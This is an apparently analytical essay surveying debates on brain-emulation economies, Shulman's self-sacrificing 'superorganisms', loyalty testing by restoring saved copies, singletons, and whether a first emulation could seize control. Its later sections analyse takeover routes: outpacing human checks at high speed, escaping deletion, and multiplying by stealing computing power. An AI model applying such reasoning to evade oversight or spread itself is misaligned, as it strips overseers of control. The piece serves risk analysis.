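| 50 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 100 | 3.8 | 24% |
| 133 | 5.1 | 50% |
| 200 | 7.7 | 91% |
| 265 | 10.2 | 99% |

The smaller the difference, the longer this takes. If the second lineage gave up only one hour in a hundred and doubled 0.99 times per period, the change would take about 51 years.

Neither lineage could double 265 times, because the population would grow by a factor of about 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the shares can change in the same way without any overall growth. Suppose there is only enough hardware for a million emulations, and in each period the lineages get places in proportion to the copies they could have made. The table still holds, but the second lineage shrinks from 990,000 members to about 10,000. Limited hardware doesn't slow the process,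 but it does make it more painful, because the second lineage's members would have to watch their numbers fall.

### Why people don't already live like this

People aren't trying to have as many descendants as possible. If they were, Bostrom says, men would donate as much sperm as they could and women would donate eggs. Our ancestors wanted sex and cared for their children, and before contraception that was enough to produce plenty of descendants. Modern life has changed faster than human nature, and Bostrom calls the result an evolutionary disequilibrium.

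Given enough time in a stable world, evolution would probably catch up. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women have averaged about nine children. He also cites research that found university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive success than women with less than seven years of schooling. But human generations are long. If each period in the example lasted 25 years, the faster-growing lineage would need more than 6,600 years to take over. Hanson thinks technology and society change too quickly for this kind of evolution to keep up.

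Slow human reproduction is also why many people are well off, since average income rises only if the economy grows faster than the population. Emulations could copy themselves in days, and each copy would inherit its original's values much more reliably than a child does. Bostrom argues that a government offering every emulation a minimum income, without limiting copying, would soon go bankrupt however fast its economy grew. Settling space wouldn't solve this. Even if settlers spread in every direction at the speed of light, the rate at which they gained resources would grow only with the square of time, and a population that kept doubling would eventually outgrow that.

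### Outsourced minds and endless work

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two ways this could go wrong. In one, which Sotala retells, minds hand over their abilities one by one. It begins when engineers learn to separate an emulated brain into modules and connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. Emulations save money by hiring these modules, even for personal decisions, which an executive module can make after scanning its client's goals. Some emulations prefer to do this work themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out.

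Eventually there might be no complete minds left, only single modules and huge colonies of them. Bostrom compares the colonies to companies and countries, which contain conscious people but probably aren't conscious themselves. If the modules aren't conscious either, this would be the outcome Bostrom warns of, a wealthy society with no conscious beings in it.

This future would be unlikely if the most efficient worker were something like a whole human mind. Bostrom accepts that this is possible, because an arithmetic module might work well only with the language module it developed alongside. But he sees no strong reason to expect it. Human minds developed in brains that couldn't copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data with other brains, but software can do both. Even a colony of modules might be conscious in some way we don't understand.

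In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers remain conscious but have no time for anything enjoyable. Humour, love, art, dancing, friendship and parenting take time away from work, so emulations that care about them fall behind. Life may then consist of repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Both scenarios can end in runaway optimisation without anyone wanting it. An emulation hires a module because its competitors have hired one, or works an extra hour because otherwise it can't pay for its hardware. It might hate the result and vote against it if it could. Before then, people would probably see domination by unfamiliar minds, since the population would still want various things but share fewer and fewer of our desires.

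A more hopeful possibility is that enjoyment helps emulations compete. Only a healthy peacock can sustain an enormous, seemingly wasteful tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health. People may tell jokes, write poems and give parties partly for similar reasons. If emulations also needed to show off their abilities, competition might preserve some of the things that make life worthwhile.

Bostrom doubts this for several reasons. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and an emulation can reproduce without one. Emulations might also have cheaper ways to prove themselves, such as paying an auditor to inspect them directly, just as a bank today relies on financial records rather than an expensive watch. And some displays have little value in themselves. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, Kwakiutl chiefs competed for status by destroying huge amounts of their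 own wealth.

An auditor could easily test how fast an emulation solves equations, but checking whether it is trustworthy might be much harder, because nobody knows how a brain stores its loyalties. Emulations might still learn who to trust by spending time together, as people do. That could preserve friendship in jobs where trust matters, but it would do little for a temporary copy that runs for only an hour. Bostrom finds it hard to rule out that display would survive, and argues only that we shouldn't count on it.

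Emulations that enjoy life could also lose the competition without dying out. If property rights were secure, they might live forever on what they already owned while other lineages took nearly everything else. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the other lineages would use up resources that could have supported better lives. He also doubts that the arrangement would last, since the richer lineages might steal from these emulations, or some of them might come to prefer growth. Many people might want minds that enjoy life to exist in the distant future, but each would be tempted to leave it to others to support them.

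### Burning the cosmic commons

Space offers more room for the same kind of competition. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a wave of settlers spreading between the stars, partly to explain why we see no sign of aliens. In the model, settlers land near a star, build up their resources and launch small ships called seeds. Most seeds are destroyed on the way, and the first to reach an empty star keeps it. Hanson assumes that colonies differ in what they want and that settlement continues long enough for selection to determine which colonies are at the front.

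Suppose each colony at the front launches a million seeds and two survive on average. The colonies have a surplus, because one survivor is enough to replace each of them. Some will use the surplus to go faster, perhaps by launching earlier or flying farther, even though fewer seeds survive. These colonies become the new front. Others can overtake them in the same way until there is no surplus left. At a stable front, only one seed per colony survives on average. In this example, a colony converts the most useful resources of its star system into a million ships and gets one new colony in return.

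The settlers would also pay much more for stronger seed ships. If the danger is the same at every point along the route and one ship in a million survives, halving the danger lets one in a thousand survive, so each stronger ship would be worth up to a thousand times as much.

The first settlers don't have to care about speed for its own sake, but after many generations those at the front will. Shulman summarises the result as settlers evolving to spend almost all available resources on faster colonisation. In Hanson's own, slightly different picture, the settlers are like a wildfire that burns the easy kindling but leaves the slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched. Settlers in a hurry have no use for resources that take a long time to exploit, so they might ignore most starlight and many clouds of gas. Those who fall behind would rush to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation.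 Much of the loss would come from leaving resources unused, and later settlers with other values might be able to use them. Hanson says he hasn't properly considered these slower waves of settlers.

*Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) reports a related result from a computer simulation in which civilisations range from ones that use their environment sustainably to "parasitic" ones that exhaust it. Allowing even slow travel between stars roughly doubled the peak number of parasitic civilisations, and faster travel increased their advantage.

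Laws could stop the race if somebody could enforce them, but police ships would have trouble catching anyone who broke them. Hanson explained on a mailing list in 1998 that the settlers at the front are already travelling as fast as they can sustain. The resources needed to catch a group that has got ahead of them grow roughly exponentially with its lead.

The main doubt is whether selection would have enough time to work. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that the settlers in Hanson's model make many short trips, which allows many generations of selection. Settlers that sent ships directly to distant galaxies would need far fewer generations, so their initial values would matter more. When two groups with the same technology race openly, Sandberg finds that the group with more resources can reach every target first. The group that started out richest would then win, so its values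 would be especially important.

Patient settlers might also save their resources without losing the race. They could travel as fast as everyone else and put off enjoying life until the front had moved on. Each ship would need extra instructions for what to do later, but these would be a tiny part of its cargo. If they slowed the ships by one part in a trillion, the settlers would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling 10 billion light-years. Keeping to the plan for so long would be difficult for people, but perhaps not for software that can check itself for errors. The plan also depends on the race having an end, because any delay would eventually be too much in an endless one. The race does end, because the universe is expanding and most galaxies are already out of reach.

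Milan Ćirković questions whether anybody would race. In *Against the Empire* (2008), he argues that interstellar travel will probably always take a lot of resources, and that fighting over occupied systems would leave a civilisation with fewer for its real goals. This is a good reason for most civilisations to stay at home, but it gives less protection against a few groups that want to expand anyway, because in the model a few are enough to start the race.

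### What has to be true

The wage result depends on hardware being cheaper than labour. If running an emulated lawyer cost $150,000 a year and lawyers earned $100,000, copying lawyers would lose money, but copying higher-paid surgeons or executives might be profitable. Wages would start to fall in one trade at a time as computers became cheaper. Whether and when costs will fall far enough depends on engineering.

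It must also be impossible to stop a willing emulation or its lenders from making another copy. Hanson's argument requires enough willing emulations that they can't conspire to keep wages high. If only three people had been scanned and each controlled all of their own copies, they might agree to make very few, and wages could stay well above the cost of hardware. The three lineages would then have money to spare, and lineages that wanted more growth would have fewer chances to displace them.

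The example of the two lineages assumes that values are heritable, so each copy wants what its original wanted. In each period, the faster lineage makes about 3.5% more copies per member than its rival. It would still lose ground if more than about 3.4% of its members took up music and friendship in each period and nobody changed in the other direction. At two weeks per period, the average member would have to change its mind within little more than a year. That isn't absurd for an emulation running a thousand times faster than a person, since it would experience that year as a thousand years. But some members of the slower lineage would probably become more ambitious as well, and an employer could prevent both changes by regularly replacing workers with fresh copies from a saved state.

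Finally, the models assume weak regulation. A government could remove the faster lineage's advantage by taxing it until it also doubled only 0.95 times per period. Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy life. A ban on creating ruthless emulations wouldn't be enough by itself if, as Bostrom thinks, some people alive today would gladly give up their leisure to make more copies. A minimum wage could also help, and Hanson agrees that such laws could raise emulations' pay.

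But the same arithmetic applies to countries. If one country taxes growth and another doesn't, the second grows like the faster lineage in the table, and its share of the world economy rises from 1% to 99% in about ten years. Shulman expects governments to abandon costly rules when they foresee this, or to lose power to rivals that never had them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep such rules, because it would have no competitors. Whether emulations could create one depends partly on how well copies of the same person can work together.

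## Theory of organisation: groups of copies that accept deletion

A world government run by emulations would need officials and soldiers who could rely on each other. Shulman thinks copies of one person could fill these roles if they cared more about their shared aims than about their own survival. He calls a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for those aims a superorganism, a word biologists use for colonies of ants or bees. Evolution favours cooperation more strongly when the benefits are larger, so he begins with what a group would gain if its members accepted deletion.

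### What the group gains

One gain comes from giving each short job to a fresh copy in its most productive state. Suppose an ordinary emulation works ten hours a day at an average of 60% of its best. It does the equivalent of six peak hours of work while occupying its hardware for 24, so fresh copies taking turns on the same machine could do four times as much. Research that Shulman cites on sleep loss, long hospital shifts and rest breaks supports the claim that people's output varies a great deal.

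Some jobs take longer than a copy stays at its peak. For these, one copy could read the client's file while still alert, and its manager could then save it again. Each part of the job would go to a separate copy made from that save, so every copy would already know the file.

None of this works if the copies object to being deleted. An emulated lawyer who wants to survive and knows that her manager will delete her at five o'clock has a good reason to spend the afternoon looking for an escape.

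The gain from peak states comes only once. Shulman expects more from repeated experiments on copies to develop better workers, because those gains can accumulate. Some discoveries will depend on quirks of one person's brain, so other lineages can't use them. The more of these discoveries a group makes, the further it gets ahead of other lineages.

The group also has to recover the cost of its experiments. If an improved worker copied itself freely, wages in its trade would soon fall to the price of hardware, and customers would get most of the benefit. Patents might help, but a pirate who stole one improved worker could staff a company with its copies. Members of a superorganism would limit their own numbers without a court order, because the group wanted the profits. A stolen member might also refuse to work for the pirate.

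When wages barely cover running costs, even a modest advantage lets a group outbid others for hardware. Shulman therefore thinks superorganisms could easily make up most of the population in an unregulated market. This follows if the advantage is real, but he compares superorganisms only with emulations that try to avoid deletion, leaving out workers who might accept a short life because they had signed a contract.

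### Why a copy might agree

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions, and that being the same person doesn't matter in itself. Someone who agrees with him might think of deletion as losing an afternoon, if another copy carries on from that morning. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers whether a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards survival, and slightly fewer towards death.

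He admits that the survey covers only part of the problem. The person who steps out of the machine remembers stepping in. But if a manager starts a copy at nine in the morning and deletes it at five, nobody remembers its day. The next copy comes from the same file, so it is more like the deleted copy's sibling than its later self.

Other people might accept deletion even if they regarded it as death. Shulman imagines a soldier who would die for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could continue her life's projects. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible might accept being replaced by a copy that would do more.

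These attitudes don't have to be common, because copies of one suitable person could fill a million jobs. Training could also strengthen them. Suppose a woman cares about her future selves but has no special feeling for copies made alongside her. She is about to become two people. She cares equally about both and would hate one to cheat the other, so she has a reason to train herself to care about fellow copies before she is copied.

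Shulman has good grounds for saying that some people hold the necessary beliefs, but it is an assumption that they would act on them. Answering a question about an imaginary machine is much easier than waiting calmly to be deleted at the end of a shift. Employers could test this by running the same saved person through many trial shifts and counting how often she resisted.

### Loyalty that starts afresh every day

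Shulman would test political loyalty in a similar way. Examiners could question copies, stage situations in which betrayal looked safe and profitable, and watch the emulated brain's software as it reached a decision. They could surprise a saved emulation as often as they liked because it would have no memory of earlier tests, whereas a human recruit learns from each test what the examiners are looking for.

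A guard that passed the tests could still become disloyal later, so Shulman suggests deleting each copy after a short period of work and replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state. If each hour of work carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning a guard disloyal, a guard that ran for ten years without a break would have a 58% chance of turning. Replacing every guard after eight hours would reduce that chance to below 0.01%. A force of a million would then contain at most about 80 disloyal guards at any time, and each would be deleted by the end of its shift.

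Rulers could use the same method on anyone. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon remarks that "Big Brother" could restore people from disk to keep their goals as he wanted them. She compares an organisation of carefully tested and restarted emulations to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know when a guard is watching. She also thinks moral objections might prevent anyone from building such an organisation.

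Restarting has its own weaknesses. If the saved guard has a flaw that the tests missed, every guard has it. An enemy who discovered a threat or argument that could make the guard change sides might use it to win over a million of them in the same hour, whereas a million different people would react in different ways.

A guard who forgets everything at the end of each shift also can't learn much. This may not matter for someone who checks passes at a gate, but a general or a scientist has to build on earlier work. Managers could save a new version of a copy whenever it had learned something useful, but the new version would also keep any change in the copy's loyalties.

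Shulman returned to this problem as a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, which deals with artificial minds in general, including emulations. It recommends letting experienced minds do long tasks under the supervision of freshly restored ones. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could block a catastrophic one. For an important choice, an institution could wake several copies of the original, brief each one differently and let them debate it. A majority vote would filter out random changes of mind.

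Voting among copies doesn't prevent drift if learning about the world changes all their values in the same way. An institution determined to keep its values could then hide the information that causes the change from its members, or stop them from doing philosophy. Shulman and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. That is an informed guess about minds nobody has built, and preventing drift this way may require an institution to stop considering whether it is right.

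An individual could use a gentler version. When an emulation edits itself, a copy of the original could judge the results, and Bostrom suggests giving that copy the authority to undo the changes within a certain time. If it did, the altered emulation would disappear, so even this arrangement works best with someone who can accept that.

### A war that kills 90% of the winners

A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman suspects that it would need emulated police to enforce the ban, and that the police might have to be a superorganism themselves to remain reliable. A country that enforced a ban would grow more slowly than one that allowed superorganisms, and in a war between them it would face an enemy much more willing to accept casualties.

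Shulman imagines two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care about their own lives. Each has weapons that could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. If the individuals attacked, each would have a 90% chance of dying. For the superorganisms, the same losses would be no worse than the deletions of an ordinary working day, because they could replace the dead on new hardware built with resources captured in the war. If the war reduced a billion of them to 100 million, doubling every two weeks would bring them back to a billion in less than seven weeks.

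Nuclear deterrence works partly because governments and citizens dread losing most of their people. A superorganism might accept that loss easily, but it would still fear retaliation that could destroy all its hardware and every saved copy. Its enemies might therefore threaten the archives instead of the population.

The example doesn't show that superorganisms would want to start a war. A group can accept the deletion of its members and still have modest aims, like those of agent A in the gamble for the world's resources. Such a group would hesitate to risk everything it had. But the groups that survive strong competition may no longer have modest aims.

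### One power as remedy and danger

Dictators depend on soldiers who can refuse to fire on a crowd and generals who can plan a coup. A superorganism could fill an army, bureaucracy and police force with copies of one tested mind and replace the copies before they changed. Shulman thinks it could assign one copy to watch every other resident. A government with this control could ban weapons of mass destruction, limit the copying of emulations and protect a liberal constitution. It could also create a permanent totalitarian state, which he counts as an existential catastrophe in itself.

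The method that stops value drift therefore makes a singleton easier to form, whatever the singleton's values. Shulman's trade-off between tyranny and unrestrained competition is based on this.

Superorganisms could form a singleton by treaty, without one conquering the others. Suppose two countries distrust each other, and copies of a different person run each government. Both would like to ban a dangerous technology, but neither wants the other's inspectors in its laboratories, because inspectors could spy. Shulman proposes joint teams with copies from both lineages, working inside a program with publicly readable code that protects them from tampering. All the inspectors see the same pictures and measurements. They can send only short, public messages, which leaves little room for secret codes, but each has a separate way to raise the alarm. Managers regularly return the inspectors to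 their saved states, so the inspectors forget any military secrets they have seen. If enough other lineages joined, the inspectors could cover the whole world, and the treaty organisation would become a singleton.

This is the most carefully argued part of his route to world government because it doesn't require the two lineages to want the same things. But it assumes that the program has no hidden flaws and that both sides trust the hardware. The two sides would also have to agree before either was far enough ahead to win without a treaty.

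In 2004, Bostrom had instead proposed a singleton as a remedy for evolution that favours joyless or unconscious workers. He thinks there are only two ways to stop such workers from taking over. The first is to prevent them from appearing. Exact copying would eliminate random errors, but new traits could still develop as minds learned, grew up or combined their modules. Preventing that might require a society that never changed or experimented, which he finds undesirable in itself. The second is to help minds that enjoy life compete, through taxes and subsidies that he thinks only a singleton could maintain.

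Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine and a moral code that people everywhere enforce, so a singleton needn't be a dictatorship. It might interfere little in daily life, and it could tolerate strange experiments because it would remain strong enough to step in if one turned out badly. It could delay settling other stars until it knew how to create settlers who wanted to obey its basic laws and would pass that desire on to their descendants.

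The danger of this remedy, as Bostrom admits at the end of his paper, is that an oppressive regime might become global and permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution run by artificial minds could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

Loyal guards could, however, protect a constitution that lets citizens change almost any law by voting, so the laws could follow public opinion while the guards stayed the same. But a fast-growing lineage could outvote everyone else unless the constitution also limited copying or votes. A founder could just as easily have the guards serve a private cause. If the founder were like agent C, nearly all the world's resources might go to that cause, and nobody would be able to object.

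Shulman also warns that competition might make emulations quite inhuman before they manage to form a singleton, which would then preserve their inhuman values. He recommends choosing, testing and cultivating the first emulations for benevolence, so that a later singleton would start from values closer to human ones. The singleton would also have to form before settlers spread too far through space for anyone to coordinate them.

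### Why Hanson expects smaller groups

In October 2011, Hanson replied to Shulman's paper in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He found two arguments in the paper. One is that evolution in general leads to superorganisms, because coordination brings huge gains and values are easy to share. The other is that emulations can share values unusually easily and gain unusually much from doing so. Hanson rejected both as reasons to expect a single group to cover the world.

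Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system could use without extra effort. He doubts that anyone can separate values so neatly from the rest of a large mind. Parts of a big organisation adapt to different circumstances, and their values may change in the process. Finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of work.

Hanson also argues from history that a single brain has more unified aims than a family or a species, and a team or firm has more unified aims than a nation. Successful groups often insist on loyalty at a small scale but achieve much less of it at a large one. If emulations made sharing values more worthwhile, he would expect somewhat larger groups than today's, but nothing close to one group that includes everybody.

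This evidence is relevant but limited, because no nation has been able to copy its most loyal official. Hanson replies that relying on short-lived copies of one central emulation would slow innovation. Copies assigned to different work learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine what they learn in one mind. Suppose a specialist lawyer scores 100 at law and 50 at accounting, a specialist accountant scores the reverse, and the best all-rounder scores 80 at both. A group that uses the all-rounder for everything produces a fifth less than one that uses both specialists. It could instead save the lawyer and the accountant as separate copies, but it would then have to keep checking that the two still wanted the same things.

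Testing emulations for loyalty also has a drawback. Biological and cultural evolution have long been fitting human minds to loyal teams, so Hanson expects that pushing them further in this direction would make them worse at something else, perhaps at thinking flexibly.

Hanson points out that agents whose values match perfectly can still coordinate badly. One of his readers added that cooperation depends on which values they share. Two identical copies that both put their own survival first will fight over hardware that can run only one of them.

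Perhaps Hanson's strongest objection is that ordinary institutions could provide most of the gains more easily. For centuries, farmers who couldn't grow enough food on their land faced starvation, and more efficient farmers often displaced them, without any of them having to be devoted to a superorganism. In his version for emulations, a person agrees before being copied that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its way. This would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but he thinks it would take much less selection than devotion to a group would.

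Hanson argues that even if loyal copies don't need courts to stop them stealing from each other, as Shulman might say, they would still need protection from other people's copies, who might rob or enslave them. Once a legal system exists to provide that protection, using it within a lineage as well should take little extra effort.

This is a good answer for offices and factories, but it is less convincing for the police, because contracts are unreliable if the people who enforce them can be bribed or have plans of their own. Shulman's restarted guards are meant for this job. So contracts might make superorganisms unnecessary in most of the economy but still leave a strong reason to use one to run the state.

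Hanson conceded in a later note that training will have some efficient scale, so all the workers in a range of jobs may be copies of one highly trained emulation, and such copies will find it a little easier to coordinate. He sees no reason to expect this to produce much more coordination at larger scales. However, a lineage that did all the legal work in a large country could still be very powerful.

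### What the argument settled

Shulman briefly answered a reader's objections in a LessWrong discussion, *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*. The reader complained that both Shulman and Hanson assumed brain emulation would be important. Shulman said he didn't expect emulation to come first and had only explored what would follow if it did. When the reader called his fear of unrestrained competition paranoid, Shulman pointed to Hanson's model of settlers burning the cosmic commons. The reader also suggested that a commission might break up any group that became too large. Shulman replied that a commission able to overcome every local challenge would itself be a singleton.

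He didn't answer Hanson's points about innovation or contracts there, though they were the most damaging part of Hanson's case against him. Hanson's post doesn't mention the most damaging part of Shulman's case, the joint inspection teams, which Shulman uses to get from separate superorganisms to a world order without shared values.

Another reader thought that the parts of a large civilisation would keep exchanging what they learned, so their values needn't evolve separately. Hanson replied that he meant only that nobody could perfectly predict one part by looking at the others, not that they would lose all contact. The reader answered that a large power can tolerate a few rebels if they are too weak to threaten it. That seems right, and it makes a singleton easier to maintain than Hanson's argument suggests, because its members would only have to agree enough to stop a serious revolt.

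Restoring a saved copy returns the whole mind to its earlier state, so nobody has to separate its values from the rest of it. Another reader thought Hanson's doubt about making that separation would defeat Shulman's argument if it was correct, but the doubt matters for members who have to keep what they learn, such as the generals and scientists.

Rivals could also resist before a singleton formed. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, Millidge argues that when somebody is about to take over, everyone else tends to band together against them, and he sees something similar in almost all ecosystems. Such resistance would make it harder for one lineage to win, but it might not keep power divided forever. Bostrom speculates that advanced minds could use mind-scanning to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. A coalition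 that did this to stop a conqueror could win the war and become a singleton itself.

### Joining minds together

Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola described another way for many minds to act as one in *Coalescing Minds* (2012). When surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, each half can afterwards behave to some extent like a separate mind. Sotala and Valpola suggest that adding connections between two brains might do the reverse. A few connections might only improve communication, but enough of them might produce a single mind.

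The proposal relies on an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work with each other. A person's memories and personality might gradually move into it, and two people could then link their extensions. The two might also exchange memories without merging permanently.

If this worked, it would weaken Hanson's objection about innovation, because a lawyer and an accountant who had once been the same person could pool what they had learned. It would also remove much of the need for anyone to accept deletion. But the proposal assumes that connected brains would learn to understand each other's signals, and nobody has merged two human minds.

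A merged mind would also be harder to predict than a restored copy. Managers who restart a guard know its values from thousands of tests, but two people who merge might end up with a compromise or with the wishes of whoever had the stronger will. Repeated mergers could produce a unified and very powerful agent with aims that none of the original people held. Like a superorganism that had conquered the world, it would have no rival to stop it.

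## Scenario analysis: could the first emulations seize control?

An emulation might also end up without rivals because it was first. In 2002, Bostrom described a scenario in which researchers emulate a person before anyone has built human-level AI. Engineers improve the emulation by running it faster, giving it more computing power or streamlining its design. Past some point it becomes clever enough to improve itself, and each improved version finds further improvements. If this happens suddenly, one mind becomes superhuman while everyone else stays roughly where they were. It could then invent new technologies, prevent anyone else from making an emulation and arrange the world to suit itself. Bostrom imagines that this mind is an egoist, whose world would contain only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable.

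### What a lone emulation would need

To seize control, an emulation would need a lead over its rivals that lasted long enough to be useful. It would need spare computers to run faster and to run more copies of itself. Its attempts at self-improvement would have to keep succeeding. It would also have to want power enough to risk trying to take it.

Bostrom's feedback loop depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the emulation's first year of research makes it twice as good at research. If the next doubling requires the same amount of work, it will take six months, and the one after that will take three. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each doubling may require more work than the last.

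| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|
| The same | 2 years |
| Twice as much | 10 years |
| Three times as much | 113 years |

In the first row, a rival who started a year later would be hopelessly behind, while in the last, rivals would have generations to catch up. Nobody knows which row best fits an emulated brain.

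A long enough lead could make success so nearly certain that even agent A, which is easily satisfied, would risk trying to seize the world's resources.

Bostrom's opening assumption now looks less plausible because other kinds of AI have advanced much faster than emulation. If very capable AI already exists when the first emulation starts running, the emulation won't be the only unfamiliar mind, and it probably won't be the most capable.

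### Why slow computers would help

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether anything predictable about the technology could make it catastrophic, and whether policy could make it safer. They concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which researchers solve the problems involved. Broadly, they think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because computers would be slower and the effects more gradual.

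Surplus hardware could allow many emulations to run as soon as the first one works. Suppose that by 2050 a million dollars' worth of computers could run one emulation at human speed, but neuroscientists don't finish the working model until 2070. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a million dollars will by then run 1,024 emulations. If neuroscientists had finished the model in 2050, the world would have had one expensive emulation to get used to before there were a thousand.

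The buyer in 2070 might instead run one emulation about 1,000 times faster than a person, if enough of the brain's work can be done in parallel. The emulation would then do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and ordinary human precautions would be very slow by comparison.

| Human response | How long it takes | How long it seems at 10 times human speed | How long it seems at 1,000 times human speed |
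|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency phone call | 10 minutes | 1.7 hours | 7 days |
| An engineer's check of a suspicious program | 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| A court order | 2 weeks | 20 weeks | 38 years |
| A new law | 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years |

An emulation running at ten times human speed would be like a very hard-working opponent, and people could still catch it with daily checks. At a thousand times human speed, it could finish a large piece of software between checks.

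But the physical world wouldn't speed up. If a factory takes six months to deliver new chips, the fast emulation will wait for what feels like 500 years. A person who speaks to it for ten seconds will keep it listening for what feels like nearly three hours, although it can then take as long as it likes to choose a reply. Speed therefore helps most with jobs that happen inside computers, such as writing programs and breaking into other machines. It helps much less with building an army of robots, unless the emulation can persuade or pay many people to build it.

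Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how large the surplus might be. His program generated 100,000 possible futures, each with random dates for sufficiently powerful computers, a good enough scanner and enough neuroscience. Emulation arrives in a given future when the last of these does. He ran the model with two sets of historical data on computing power:

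| Last to arrive | Share of futures, first data set | Share of futures, second data set | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | 32% | Plenty of warning, since animal emulations would work first |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | A few scanned people might be the templates for many copies |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | A breakthrough could come suddenly |

When computing power arrives last, there is no surplus, because each emulation costs between a million and a billion dollars. In the other futures, the surplus can be enormous. A million dollars buys fewer than a thousand emulations in half of all the futures, but in the most extreme quarter the number reaches several billion. The largest surpluses occur when the brain turns out to be simpler than expected but nobody discovers this until computers have become extremely powerful. Sandberg isn't sure how seriously to take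 those cases, and he says that the model mostly combines his own guesses. Even the most likely bottleneck depends on which data he uses.

"Sooner is safer" is therefore only partly right. If scanning or neuroscience is holding emulation back, faster progress there brings it forward and shrinks the hardware surplus. If computers are holding it back, there is no surplus, and faster chips would bring emulation forward without making it more gradual. In Sandberg's model, futures limited by scanning or neuroscience tend to come earlier than those limited by hardware, so an early date doesn't guarantee a small surplus.

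An emulation with no surplus would also be easier to contain. Sandberg finds that most early emulations would use much more energy than a brain, and one that needed its own power station could not run secretly on someone's laptop.

Surplus hardware also makes the other three conditions in Bostrom's scenario more likely. If the four conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four would be about 6%. But an emulation running fast on surplus hardware gets more use out of a short lead, does more research on itself and has more reason to think it would win. If surplus hardware still had a 50% chance but raised the chance of each other condition to 80%, the chance of all four would be about 26%. These percentages are invented, but they show how treating the conditions as independent can make a takeover look too unlikely.

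People may also make the opposite mistake, which Bostrom calls good-story bias, and overestimate the probability of events that would make a good film because they have seen so many films like that. One brilliant mind escaping from a laboratory and conquering the world would make a better film than humans slowly losing their property through unfavourable tax law, but the slow loss could be the likelier way for people to lose control.

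### Scanning brains before understanding them

Eckersley and Sandberg also find that emulation may be safer if people scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. They consider this prediction weaker than their first and more dependent on the scenario.

An emulation needs a scan of a particular brain and the rules by which neurons compute and change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats these as two largely independent problems. The rules would presumably be much the same for everyone. If 500 people's scans were already in storage when somebody worked out the rules, all 500 emulations could start within a short time, and a dangerous one would face 499 others with similar abilities. If the rules came first, the first person scanned might be the only emulation until the second scan was ready.

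Scanning first might also slow down self-improvement. Researchers who emulated a brain by copying its parts, without knowing what most of them did, would have trouble redesigning it, and so would the emulation itself. The emulation could still run faster and make copies of itself, since neither requires understanding the mind.

Unfortunately, this finding is in tension with the first one. If the scans sit in storage for a long time before neuroscience advances enough to use them, computers will get cheaper in the meantime. The breakthrough could then arrive suddenly, in a field everyone else had stopped watching, with hardware available for millions of copies. After twenty years of waiting, there would be 500 different emulations and, on the earlier assumption about prices, about a thousand times the hardware needed to run each of them.

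A varied population also protects people only if its members are independent. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that scanning a human brain will always be a large physical undertaking. If so, one government or company might pay for all 500 scans and keep them in the same building. The owner could then run the most obedient person's emulation and leave the other 499 switched off.

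### If computers are easy to steal

Third, Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if computer owners could enforce their property rights in computing time. If computing time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to be more destabilising for relations between countries.

In Hanson's wage model, an honest emulation can make copies only as fast as lenders will finance them, but one that steals computing power doesn't have this limit. Suppose ten emulations each break into enough machines every week to run one more copy, and every copy does the same. After 20 weeks there would be more than ten million of them, as long as there were still machines to take. None of them would need a loan or a job, and none would pay a tax on copying.

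Computing power would matter to governments because it would limit how many emulations a country could run. An enemy that took over a country's data centres could replace the emulated workers and engineers there with its own people the same day, so each side would have a reason to attack first. If computers were secure, a country that wanted more emulations would have to buy or build more hardware, which its neighbours could see.

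One scenario in Eckersley and Sandberg's paper is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of a science-fiction project. Security researchers have had a similar worry about ordinary computers. *Computing Under Occupation* imagines a 2015 in which all personal computers are under hostile control. It suggests that defenders may have to accept that the security war is lost for now, partly because computers keep getting more complicated and connected. It therefore looks for ways to keep working on occupied machines and to make those machines worthless to the occupiers without doing too much damage to one's own.

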